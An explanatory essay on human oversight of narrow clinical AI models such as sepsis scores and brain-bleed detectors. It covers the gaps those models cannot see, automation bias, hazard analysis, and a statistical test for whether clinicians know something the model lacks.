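# Human Oversight of Narrow Clinical AI Models: When Review Covers the Risks a Model Was Not Built to See

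## What a narrow clinical model does, and why a human is asked to review it

A narrow clinical model is software trained to give one kind of output, such as a risk score or a label of "normal" or "abnormal", from a fixed set of inputs. Hospitals use these models to sort heart recordings, move urgent head scans up a radiologist's queue, and warn staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, the organ failure that can follow an infection. By August 2025, 731 US hospitals were running the second version of a sepsis model from the records company Epic Systems, according to the company's count, reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

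These models make mistakes, and they cannot report many of the dangers a patient may face. The usual answer is human review, in which a clinician looks at the output, decides whether to act on it, and is supposed to catch whatever the model got wrong or left out. How much the clinician has to add depends on how the developers built the model.

### Inputs, label, training goal, threshold

A narrow clinical model uses only the inputs it is given. Annalise Enterprise CTB Triage Trauma, a brain-bleed detector that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2023, analyses CT scans of the head taken without contrast dye. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, a risk score from Prenosis, uses up to 22 predetermined values from the patient's electronic record, as specified in its FDA authorisation (FDA, 2024). Eko Health's murmur software analyses sound files and heart-rhythm traces that a clinician records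 with the company's digital stethoscopes.

The label is the answer developers want the model to reproduce. For the brain-bleed detector, radiologists marked more than 200,000 scans for four kinds of bleeding in or around the brain, according to FDA's (2023) summary. Sepsis is harder to label, so researchers usually rely on a rule. To evaluate the Epic model, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as septic if a standard organ-failure score worsened by two points or more around the time of a suspected infection. An infection counted as suspected if staff had ordered a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics within a set window. A septic patient whom nobody cultured or treated is therefore labeled as not having sepsis, and a model trained on such labels learns to repeat the staff's oversights.

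The training goal ties the inputs to the label. Write x for one patient's inputs and y for the label, 1 if the condition is present and 0 if it is absent. The model is a formula f with adjustable numbers inside it, and f(x) is a score. Training changes those numbers to make the average penalty over N examples as small as possible:

(1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The penalty L grows as the score and the label disagree. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Only this penalty enters the sum, so if the developers want a missed cancer to count for more than a false alarm, they have to write that into L. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, pointed out that dermatologists tend to call a doubtful mole malignant because missing a cancer is much more harmful than raising a false alarm, and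 that training a model only for accuracy does not build in this caution.

The threshold comes last. It is the score above which the software raises a flag, and raising it reduces false alarms but misses more true cases. FDA's summary gives results for the brain-bleed detector at several settings. For bleeding between the brain and the skull, on thin-slice scans, the lowest setting flagged 91.4% of scans with a bleed and correctly left 86.7% of those without one unflagged. The highest setting flagged 86.5% of scans with a bleed and left 96.9% of the others unflagged. Different hospitals can also need different thresholds. Epic's model scores each patient from 0 to 100, and Wong and colleagues calculated the cut-off needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each of four US health systems. It was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a patient scoring 30 would set off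 an alarm at Michigan but not at Emory.

A model's intended use is the task, patients, equipment and setting for which its developers designed and tested it. The FDA limits the brain-bleed detector to patients aged 22 or over, to clinicians qualified to read head scans, and to reordering the queue. Clinicians are not to use its results "to rule out specific findings". The Sepsis ImmunoScore covers only patients for whom someone already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture, so the first suspicion has to come from a person.

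### Wrong within the task, silent outside it

Two patients can have identical heart recordings even though one of them fainted on the stairs that morning. A model whose only input is the recording will give the same output for both, and no amount of extra training will let it distinguish them, because the fainting appears only in the patient's history.

A model can also miss a danger that is visible in its inputs because it has no output for it. A brain tumour may be clear on a head scan, but a model with four labels for bleeding has no label for tumours. The tumour might raise a bleeding score by accident, but the flag would then read "bleed". Manufacturers disclose this limit. The FDA indications for another detector, CuraRad-ICH, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces from public records, exclude using it to direct attention to "anomalies other than acute ICH" (fresh bleeding inside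 the skull).

A model can be right every time on its own task and still leave a danger unreported. A brain-bleed detector that never missed a bleed and never raised a false alarm would raise no flag on a scan showing a large tumour and no bleeding. That output would be correct and would count as a success in a study of the detector's accuracy, but it would not make the patient any safer. The tumour is an unanticipated risk, which means a danger that the designers did not represent in the model's inputs, outputs or training goal.

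Errors within the model's task are a different kind of failure and are much easier to count. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* compared a commercial detector with the original radiology reports on 4,946 emergency head scans from 18 hospitals. The software missed 12.4% of the bleeds and wrongly flagged 1.9% of scans. The radiologists' reports missed 10.9% of the bleeds. A neuroradiologist re-examined only the scans on which the software and the report disagreed, so the figures exclude any bleed that both missed. The lack of overlap between the two sets of misses therefore does not show that human review would catch every bleed the software misses.

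Heart-sound classifiers show how easily a user can confuse the two failures. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to judge recordings with the help of a simulated classifier that returned "normal" or "abnormal". "Abnormal" covered murmurs and other pathological flow noises, but not rhythm disturbances or hearts that beat too fast or too slowly. "Normal" therefore meant only that the classifier had found no such noise, so it could correctly label a dangerously irregular heartbeat "normal". The participants had read the definition in their instructions, but a doctor in a busy clinic may well take the word in its everyday sense. Eko's commercial product can also detect one rhythm disorder, atrial fibrillation, when a rhythm trace is available,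 but the product description in Innolitics' *Eko Foundation Analysis Software with Transformers (EFAST) (K251494)* states that it "does not identify other arrhythmias".

Something outside a model's task can cause a mistake inside it. *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool* lists severe image artefacts, the after-effects of surgery, foreign bodies and other brain disease as things that occur in ordinary practice but may be missing from the training scans. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a hypothetical sepsis model that learned to associate intensive care with sepsis because most of its training cases came from there. As a result, it underestimates the risk of sepsis in sick patients on general wards. Challen and colleagues argued that a model should give no prediction when its data are unfamiliar or incomplete, and warned that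 many will give a confident one anyway.

A model can also fail to warn staff about the condition it was built to detect. Epic advises hospitals to disregard its sepsis model's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, because the scores vary too much. At the University of Michigan, 30.1% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that window, before the model could give a usable score. When there is no alarm, ward staff can't tell whether the model has found a low risk or lacks the data for a reliable score.

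Catching a wrong output is quite a different job for a reviewer from noticing a danger outside the model's task. A radiologist can check a wrong output against the scan and disagree with it, but the model produces no output about a danger outside its task, so the reviewer has to think of the question unprompted.

### What human oversight means, and where it happens

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when its processes, its outputs or the context of its use create a risk. Under this definition, a hospital has to assign the job to someone, because having a clinician nearby is not enough. Oversight works if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a signature on a form cannot show.

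A hospital can involve a human reviewer in three ways. One is approval of each case, where a clinician must accept or change the model's output before it affects the patient's care. For example, a radiologist may correct an AI-drafted report before signing it.

Staff cannot practically approve every score from a model that runs all the time. Epic's software recalculates every patient's score every 15 minutes, and the median patient at Michigan generated 93 scores. Staff instead monitor the model and can intervene, which usually means that they respond when a score crosses the threshold, so they review only the scores that cross it. At a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, the other 40% set off no alarm before sepsis begins, and a nurse will not find them by reviewing alarms, however carefully.

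The third place is bulk review of results, where a senior radiologist audits a few months of readings, or a safety officer watches for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, equipment or practice change. Bulk review can reveal a pattern that no single case would show, but it comes too late for most of the patients whose results make up the pattern. Gaube and colleagues call the first two places real-time oversight and the third systemic oversight. They add a compliance layer, in which someone enforces legal and contractual duties, for instance by requiring the developer to retrain the model. One person can hold several of these roles, as when a radiologist overrides a wrong flag and also reports it to the safety officer.

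Triage software shows why it matters what the human is reviewing. The brain-bleed detector only moves scans up the queue and never lowers a scan's existing priority, so a radiologist still reads every scan. But every scan that moves up makes others wait longer, and a patient with a missed bleed or another emergency may be among those waiting. The radiologist can correct the diagnosis when reading that patient's scan, but can't undo the delay.

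### Automation bias

People who work with automated systems tend to rely on the system's output instead of checking for themselves. Psychologists call this automation bias. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes two forms of it. In an error of commission, the user follows incorrect advice, as when a radiologist sees a calcium deposit but reports a bleed because the software flagged one. In an error of omission, the user fails to act because nothing prompted them to.

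The second form matters more for narrow models, because a narrow model doesn't alert anyone to problems outside its task. In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants whose safety software failed to alert them to prescribing errors missed more of those errors than participants who had no such software. Challen and colleagues noted reports that the bias is strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal, which is also the output a model will usually give when a case carries an unanticipated risk.

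Hospitals often buy these tools to reduce workload, and AHRQ observes that clinicians may have to review the outputs less carefully to get that benefit, so it would be wrong to blame inadequate review on carelessness.

### The claim, step by step

Current guidance relies on the reviewer to make up for the model's limits. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, BMJ Future Health (2026) reports. NHS guidance in Britain requires a human to take the final decision, according to Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024) in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*. But *Beyond Automation*, a 2026 framework for medical responsibility, warns that a process with a human formally in the loop "may remain substantively machine-led".

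The argument for this claim has four steps. Suppose the heart-sound classifier returns "normal" for the patient who fainted, who has an irregular heartbeat but no murmurs.

1. The reviewer has relevant knowledge that the model lacks. Here that is the fainting. Habli and colleagues give the more general example of the "end of the bed" test, the impression a clinician forms by simply looking at a patient, which is not in the electronic data. If the reviewer is a remote specialist who receives only the recording and the label, this step may already have failed.
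2. The reviewer notices the problem in time. Knowing about the fainting is not enough. The reviewer has to connect it with the recording and see that "normal" leaves the question of rhythm open, before the patient goes home.
3. The reviewer trusts that judgement over the model's. FDA takes this risk seriously enough to list overreliance among the health risks of sepsis software, and it relies on labelling, interface design and usability testing to contain it.
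4. The reviewer can act on it. That takes the authority to override the output, and something useful to do next, such as ordering a heart-rhythm trace. Gaube and colleagues treat these as two separate conditions, since a clinician may have full authority and no available test.

Review compensates for the model only if all four steps succeed. The chance that a reviewer rescues the patient is therefore the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. If that chance were 90% at every step, an invented figure, the reviewer would rescue about 66 patients in 100. If it fell to 50% at the third step, the reviewer would rescue about 36, and even perfect performance on the other three steps would raise that only to 50.

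The model's output can also lower the odds at the second and third steps. A doctor who would pick up an irregular heartbeat unaided may not listen for one when the output is "normal". A hospital that estimates those odds from how well its clinicians do without the software will probably set them too high.

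## Listing the risks the model was not built to see

A reviewer who knows in advance what a model leaves out knows what to look for. Somebody therefore has to identify and list the omissions, preferably before the hospital starts using the model. This requires the manufacturer's documentation and clinicians who know the ward or clinic where the model will run, but not access to the model's code.

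Listing these risks is still useful after a model has regulatory approval. A product needs a CE mark before it can be sold in the EU, but *The EU AI Act*, a 2026 compliance guide for healthcare facilities, calls the mark "a prerequisite, not a substitute" for the hospital's own checks, since some risks emerge only with local patients and conditions.

### Comparing the model with the clinic

The method is to set the model's specification beside the real clinical situation and write down every difference.

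1. List everything the model receives. Ask an experienced clinician what else they would want to know before deciding about such a patient.
2. List every output the model can give. Ask what else could be wrong with someone who arrives with the same complaint.
3. Find out which patients, hospitals and machines supplied the training and test data, and compare them with the hospital's own. Ask for accuracy by subgroup as well as overall.
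4. Find out who or what produced the labels. Ask whether the label is the thing clinicians care about or a stand-in for it.
5. Find out what training rewarded. Ask whether a fatal mistake counted for more than a trivial one.
6. Follow one result from the scanner or the patient record to the screen. Ask what staff would see if it never arrived.

Each difference is a gap, and its entry on the list is much more useful if it describes a patient. A radiologist who reads "misses thin bleeds along the folds of membrane inside the skull" knows where to look twice, but can't act on "may perform less well in some populations." The entry should also record how the gap would show up and whether a single patient's case could reveal it.

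### Seven kinds of gap

The simplest kind is a missing input. The AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London, uses 48 items from the electronic record to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that the record cannot capture some fluid losses, such as those through the skin and breath. The software could therefore recommend more fluid when a clinician at the bedside can see that the patient is already waterlogged. An input can also be wrong. A clinician may ignore a wildly abnormal blood result that looks like a sampling error, while the software may treat it as accurate.

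When a disease has no output label, the model may not flag it, as with the tumour on the head scan, or may return a confident wrong answer. Before replacing a failed artificial joint, surgeons need to know which implant the patient has, and some software identifies it from an X-ray. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a 2026 review, lists unknown implants among the main failures of these tools. Unless its developers gave it a way to decline, a classifier with a fixed catalogue must return a name from that catalogue even when the patient's implant isn't in it, and the surgical team may then prepare for the wrong operation. Buying more models only partly helps. Most radiology models look for one finding in one type of image, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, so a hospital that runs dozens of them still has no answer for findings that none of them covers.

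New patients or new equipment can change how a model fails as well as how often. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* tested a bleed detector on 495 scans of patients treated through a catheter for a blocked brain artery. The software found 95.9% of the bleeds, more than the 91.9% found in routine radiology reports, but it also flagged 15.4% of the scans without a bleed, compared with 3.7% for the reports. Most of the false alarms arose where dark, damaged tissue lay beside tissue of normal or slightly raised brightness. Challen and colleagues describe an eye-disease model that worked on scans from one machine but not another until its developers added a step to make the images comparable. A hospital that sees accuracy fall may not be able to tell which difference caused it. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Deep Learning-Based Detectors for Intracranial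 Hemorrhage Subtype Localization*, for example, could not fully separate the effects of scanners, patients and labelling habits.

An average error rate can hide a subgroup on which the model performs badly. The Radiological Society of North America's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* describes a Korean study in which commercial software missed 14% of 1,097 invasive breast cancers on mammograms. The misses were more common among small tumours, tumours in dense breast tissue, and those outside the usual areas of the breast. Radiologists judged 62% of the missed cancers visible enough to act on. A radiologist who knows which cancers the software tends to miss can spend extra time on mammograms showing dense tissue, which the overall 14% figure gives no reason to do.

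Challen and colleagues use the phrase "insensitivity to impact" for a model's failure to account for how serious an error is. In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 moles are malignant. Model A misses ten cancers and raises no false alarms, so it is right 99.0% of the time. Model B misses one cancer and wrongly flags 40 harmless moles, so it is right 95.9% of the time. Training for accuracy favours A. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a missed cancer does c units, A's errors do 10c units and B's do c + 40. B is therefore safer whenever c is greater than about 4.4, and few doctors would put it lower than that.

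Grading a model's misses by severity shows whether they matter in practice. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a detector at the University Hospital of Poitiers that found 88.8% of bleeds after head injury. A neuroradiologist and a neurosurgeon then reviewed the 11 bleeds it had missed. Ten were grade 1 on a severity scale and one was grade 2. The grade 2 patient went home after four days of observation without an operation. The detection rate would still have been 88.8% if all 11 patients had needed surgery.

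The Poitiers study also shows the effect of a technical fault. Of 819 head scans after injury, 67 had no AI report in the hospital's image archive, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. If bleeds were as common among those patients as among the rest (14.4%), about ten of them had one, nearly as many as the software missed by misreading scans. The software's published accuracy does not include these cases. The Poitiers software sent a "no findings" report for a clear scan, so an attentive radiologist could notice that a report was missing. If a tool reports only positive results, the radiologist cannot tell from a missing report whether the scan was clear or the software crashed.

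A misleading label is the hardest gap to spot because the model can predict the label accurately. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an algorithm that used medical spending as a stand-in for medical need and systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. Patients who get less care than they need also cost less, so a model that predicts cost correctly will rate them as healthier than they are.

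Sepsis labels raise a different worry. They depend partly on what staff ordered, so a model may only be detecting the staff's own suspicion. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) tested this using the AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. Counting only predictions made before staff ordered cultures and antibiotics made little or no difference. Counting only those made before the first lactate test, another common step in a sepsis work-up, lowered the AUC to 0.75 under one definition of sepsis, although a second measure of performance rose. These results give the worry limited support.

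### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large US project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. In a comparison that Gregory Cooper and colleagues published in 1997, neural networks were the most accurate of several methods. These models contain many internal numbers that a reader cannot interpret individually. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why the project nevertheless decided against using them on patients.

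One of the other methods was less accurate but produced written rules that people could read. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Clinically this is backwards, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

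The label recorded whether a patient died after whatever care they had received. The model was therefore estimating

P(death | patient's features, the care such patients usually got)

while a doctor deciding on admission needed

P(death | patient's features, sent home).

A patient who would recover anywhere faces about the same risk with or without hospital care. An asthma patient faces a much higher risk without it, and a model with no input for treatment can't distinguish the two risks. A hospital that followed the prediction would have sent asthma patients home, removing the care that made them look safe. An ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the flaw. The test patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same care, so the dangerous rule would have improved the model's score.

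People found the flaw by reading the rule and knowing something about asthma. The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern, but nobody could have read it there. Caruana and colleagues stress that the team could have fixed the asthma problem, for instance by retraining the network without asthma patients or dropping asthma from its inputs. But the team could not find out what else needed fixing. Pregnant women with pneumonia may also get aggressive treatment, so the network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The project chose logistic regression, which gives each input a single weight. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the team could correct it by changing one number. On one of the datasets, choosing logistic regression meant accepting an AUC of 0.77 instead of 0.86.

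Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of these patients with a more flexible kind of readable model. It adds up a score for each input and for a few pairs of inputs, and a person can inspect each score as a graph. The asthma pattern reappeared, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected, but had not confirmed, that patients with these two conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk on the work, adds that the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system happened not to produce rules about them.

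The graphs also showed a gap in the inputs. For 91% of patients the heart rate was recorded as zero, meaning "normal or not measured", and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A hospital that entered a true reading of 80 would have given the model a value that was absent from its training data.

The new model was easier to read than random forests and at least as accurate, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.846. But it works best when each input already means something to a doctor, as age and asthma do. A single pixel in a brain scan doesn't, so a hospital looking for gaps in an image model has to rely much more on testing it group by group.

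### From checklists to hazard analysis

Challen and colleagues published one of the early checklists of clinical AI hazards in 2019. Their near-term hazards were a mismatch between training and use, insensitivity to impact, opaque predictions, and "unsafe failure", or answering without enough data. They listed self-fulfilling prediction as a longer-term hazard. For example, a model predicts that certain cancer patients will do badly, doctors offer them palliative instead of curative treatment, and the resulting deaths confirm the prediction. As in the asthma case, the label hides the effect of care, but here that effect is to raise the death rate rather than lower it. The checklist is still a good source of questions, such as whether a label records an outcome or a clinical opinion, but it does not tell a safety team how to get from a general hazard to a specific patient.

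Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, took that further step for the AI Clinician. With expert clinicians and the published literature, they defined four dangerous decisions:

- giving little or no treatment for very low blood pressure
- giving the maximum dose of vasopressors to a patient whose blood pressure is already high
- giving no fluid to a patient who has low blood pressure and probably too little fluid
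- giving the maximum fluid to a patient who has normal blood pressure and has already had too much

They then counted how often each decision occurred at 984,269 points in past patients' treatment. Human clinicians had made one of the four dangerous decisions 21,489 times, or at about 2.2% of the points. The original model would have recommended one of them 20,079 times. Its training had rewarded only survival at 90 days, so the researchers added a penalty for each dangerous decision and trained it again. The retrained model recommended one of them 18,929 times.

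That is 12% fewer than the clinicians, but only about 6% fewer than the original model. Naming a hazard and penalising it in training left most of the dangerous recommendations in place, so a reviewer would still have to watch for them. The four hazard definitions also have gaps. A patient with a brain bleed and vessel spasm may need unusually high blood pressure, but the analysis would count the correct treatment as unsafe. Festor and colleagues acknowledge this and name further hazards they had not yet covered, including rapid fluid infusions for patients with heart failure.

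More recent analyses pay closer attention to the person using the software. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) use System-Theoretic Process Analysis in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*. The analyst starts from the losses to prevent, diagrams who controls what, and asks how each action could cause harm if taken, omitted or mistimed. The last step is to explain why that might happen, for example because a clinician misread an explanation. Hagiwara and colleagues argue that the method Festor and colleagues followed does little to represent interactions between clinicians and software. But their own analysis deliberately leaves out data quality, algorithm failures and image acquisition, where most of the seven kinds of gap arise, so a hospital needs both sorts of analysis.

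Sebin and Karaman Sebin assign a responsible person, a warning sign and a response to each stage at which a flaw could pass on towards a patient. For example, if a subgroup is badly under-represented in the data, the hospital delays deployment until the developer has addressed the problem. They want the checks repeated after any material change. Little evidence supports these measures yet. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, examined 25 reviews and found that local validation and subgroup audits featured prominently in the recommendations, but mature evidence from routine care was sparse.

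### A worked table for a brain-bleed detector

*Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent evidence for such a table. The researchers ran a commercial detector from Aidoc on 2,153 emergency head scans at Geneva University Hospitals without showing the radiologists its results. Senior radiologists' final reports served as the answer key. The software found 84.0% of the 331 bleeds, and the trainee radiologists on call found 96.4%.

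The table combines those results with the studies of other detectors.

| Gap | How it would show | One patient or many? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input: the detector receives the scan but not the history | No flag for a patient on blood thinners who fell three weeks ago | One, if the reviewer knows the history |
| No output label: a tumour | No flag, or a false "bleed" flag. Dense masses caused 16 of the 101 false alarms that Pedrini and colleagues counted | One, once a radiologist reads the scan |
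| New patients: people just treated for a blocked brain artery | More false alarms, as in the study of 495 such scans | One shows a false alarm; only many show the higher rate |
| Unfamiliar material: surgical staples | Bright streaks flagged as a bleed, as a radiologist told Works in Progress | One |
| Misleading label: the radiologists who marked the training scans overlooked faint bleeds | The detector misses the same bleeds, and a comparison with similar radiologists' reports counts it as correct | Possibly neither, without follow-up or an independent second reading |
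| Poorly served subgroup: subdural bleeds, which lie between the brain and its outer membrane | 58.5% found, against 84.0% of all bleeds | One shows a miss; only many show the pattern |
| Indifference to seriousness: the same flag for a 2 mm bleed and a massive one | Both scans get the same priority | One shows the severity; only many show whether the misses are the dangerous ones |
| Technical fault: no result arrives | No report, as for 67 scans in the study by Mabit and colleagues | One, if staff expect a "no findings" report; otherwise only a count of scans against results |

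The subdural row affects whether one hospital can rely on another's figures, because overall sensitivity, the share of all bleeds that the software finds, is an average weighted by how common each type is. In Geneva, subdural bleeds on their own made up 65 of the 331 cases. The software found 38 of those 65 (58.5%) and 240 of the other 266 (90.2%), or 84% overall. At a hospital with many elderly patients who fall, subdural bleeds might make up 40% of cases. The same software, performing equally well on each type, would then find 0.4 × 58.5% + 0.6 × 90.2%, or about 78% of bleeds.

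The finer breakdown is less certain. The detector found only two of eight chronic subdural bleeds, the slow kind that can follow a minor fall. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 59%. The result justifies putting chronic bleeds on the list, but 25% is too uncertain to quote as the detector's accuracy on them.

Pedrini and colleagues also found that 19 of the 27 subdural bleeds the detector missed were fresh and only 2 to 5 mm thick, mainly along the folds of membrane that divide the brain. Thickening of those folds caused 35 of the 101 false alarms. A radiologist should therefore distrust the detector's results in that area, whether or not it flags a bleed.

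The last column helps to divide the work. A reviewer can deal with a staple or a tumour while reading the scan. To discover that a detector is weak on subdural bleeds, somebody has to combine results from many patients, as they do when monitoring for drift.

### Can anyone list the unanticipated?

An obvious objection is that nobody can list an unanticipated risk, because listing it means someone has anticipated it. Surgeons and safety engineers make a similar point. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a 2026 white paper, accepts that "not all risks will be predictable", and Habli, Lawton and Porter argue that nobody can fully settle a system's safety at the design stage.

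A risk that the model's designers left out may still be familiar to a ward nurse. More importantly, people can list kinds of gap even when they cannot list specific events. Every narrow model has a fixed set of inputs, outputs and training patients, so something relevant always lies outside each of them. In the pneumonia project, reviewers could have found the asthma problem without guessing it in advance, by asking whether treatment had affected the label and then which patients doctors treat unusually aggressively. A respiratory physician could have named several such groups in a few minutes.

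That project also shows the limits of the reply, because knowing the kind of flaw did not lead the team to every instance of it. They understood the flaw well enough to reject their most accurate model because of it, yet the chest-pain and lung-disease patterns went unrecognised until 2015. A second checker who works without the list, whether another clinician or a general-purpose AI, might find some of the flaws the list misses.

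The list also misses other risks. Two gaps that are harmless separately can be dangerous together, as when a detector that is weak on chronic bleeds also stops sending reports on the night an elderly patient comes in after a fall. New infections and treatments appear after the list is finished. The software can change how staff behave, for instance if doctors order more scans because they expect the software to sort them. The list also contains no frequencies, so it can't show how large the remaining danger is.

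A longer list of risks is not always safer, because a radiologist working through a queue of night-time scans will not check each scan against 40 entries. The hospital has to pick out the few risks that could seriously harm a patient and that a reviewer could recognise from the scan and the patient's history, and find another safeguard for the rest.

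## What the reviewer must know that the model does not

To recognise a danger that a model leaves out, a reviewer has to know something the model doesn't take into account. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in 1954. A formula predicts that a person will go to the cinema this week. An observer who knows that the person has just broken a leg correctly predicts that they will stay at home. The formula has no input for broken legs, and a statistician would have trouble adding one, because very few people in the data would have broken a leg.

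Meehl's main finding was that simple formulas usually predicted at least as well as clinicians in the studies he reviewed, although people often cite the broken leg in defence of human judgement. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes the preface Meehl added in 1996, by which time clinicians had predicted more accurately in no more than 5% of 136 such comparisons.

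Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl suggested a reason in *Science* in 1989. In a passage quoted by CogSci Summaries, a collection of notes on cognitive science, they wrote that clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'". Suppose, using invented numbers, that a formula is right about 80 of 100 patients and a reviewer overrides it for 20 of them. Five of the 20 are real broken-leg cases, and overriding the formula corrects its mistakes. The other 15 only look like exceptions. If the formula was right about 12 of those, the reviewer corrects three more mistakes but adds 12 new ones, and the total falls to 76. A reviewer who overrode only the five real exceptions would have reached 85. When all errors matter equally, overriding a yes-or-no output improves accuracy only if the output is wrong more than half the time in the cases the reviewer picks.

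Meehl's example is persuasive because the observer is certain of the fact and nearly certain of its effect. Few clinical observations meet both conditions.

### A test for private information

A reviewer's private information is whatever the reviewer knows, and the model lacks, that bears on the outcome. Comparing the reviewer's accuracy with the model's will not show whether there is any. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, explain why with a made-up case in which the outcome is

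Y = X + U + noise

An algorithm receives X and makes the best possible use of it. An expert observes both X and U but registers only whether each is above or below average. This reasoning is so crude that the expert can be much less accurate than the algorithm. But the expert's forecast still reflects U, and no algorithm restricted to X can recover that information.

Alur and colleagues therefore ask instead whether, among patients with the same inputs, the clinician's decision helps to predict the outcome. Their test needs only past patients' inputs, the clinicians' decisions and the outcomes.

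1. Pair up patients whose inputs are identical or, failing that, as close as possible.
2. Count the errors in the clinicians' real decisions about these patients.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two decisions, so that each patient gets the decision the clinician made about the other.
4. Count the errors again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and work out how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

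If the clinicians relied only on the algorithm's inputs, with some random variation, a swap is as likely to remove errors as to add them. If swaps nearly always add errors, the clinicians must have known something that the inputs left out.

Suppose a hospital has 100 pairs of patients, the model's inputs are identical for both patients in each pair, and doctors decided whom to admit. In most pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions would not change the number of errors, because they admitted both patients or because both patients had the same outcome. The other six pairs are informative because the doctors admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of the two came to harm. The doctors admitted the right patient in five of these pairs and the wrong one in the sixth.

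Six coin flips have 64 equally likely outcomes. In one, all six pairs are right, which is better than the doctors' result, and in six, exactly five are right, which ties it. Counting half of the ties, chance would do as well as the doctors in (1 + 3)/64 of the outcomes, or about 6%. That is suggestive but falls short of the usual 5% standard. If the doctors had been right in 10 of 12 informative pairs, the same proportion, the figure would be about 1%.

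### Emergency doctors and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three US emergency departments between 2014 and 2018 with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit. The standard aid is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts about the patient, including pulse, blood pressure, haemoglobin and any fainting, into a number from 0 to 23. It is far simpler than a neural network but just as narrow. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

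The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor came back to be admitted within 30 days. The table compares the doctors with three simple rules.

| Who gets admitted | Share of all patients | Share of patients with a bad outcome | Share of other patients sent home | Decisions correct |
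|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own choice | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

On these figures, the score predicts about as well as the doctors, or better, but the swap test found that the doctors had extra information. In the 100 closest pairs, as in the example above, a swap would have added errors in five pairs and removed them in one. The researchers' shuffles put the probability of doing as well by chance at 6.1%. With 1,000 pairs, all still identical on the nine inputs, a swap would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in two, and none of 1,000 shuffles did as well as the real decisions.

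The test can't identify what the doctors knew. Alur and colleagues suggest blood thinners as one possibility. These drugs make severe bleeding more likely, but the score has no input for them. They may also be missing from the electronic record of a patient with little previous care, whereas a doctor can ask the patient about them.

The doctors' information was real, but it changed few decisions. Tossing a coin between the two patients in each of the 44 informative pairs would have produced about 44 errors. The doctors made four, or about 40 fewer among 2,000 patients. The other 956 pairs are weak evidence of what the doctors knew, largely because they admitted almost everybody.

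A hospital repeating the test should expect two difficulties. First, admission can change the outcome, because an admitted patient is easier to treat urgently. In this study a different specialist usually decided on the treatment, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Second, the test suits models with few inputs better than models that read brain scans, because no two scans are identical. A hospital could instead pair scans that received the same model output, but then a positive result might only mean that radiologists read the scan better than the model.

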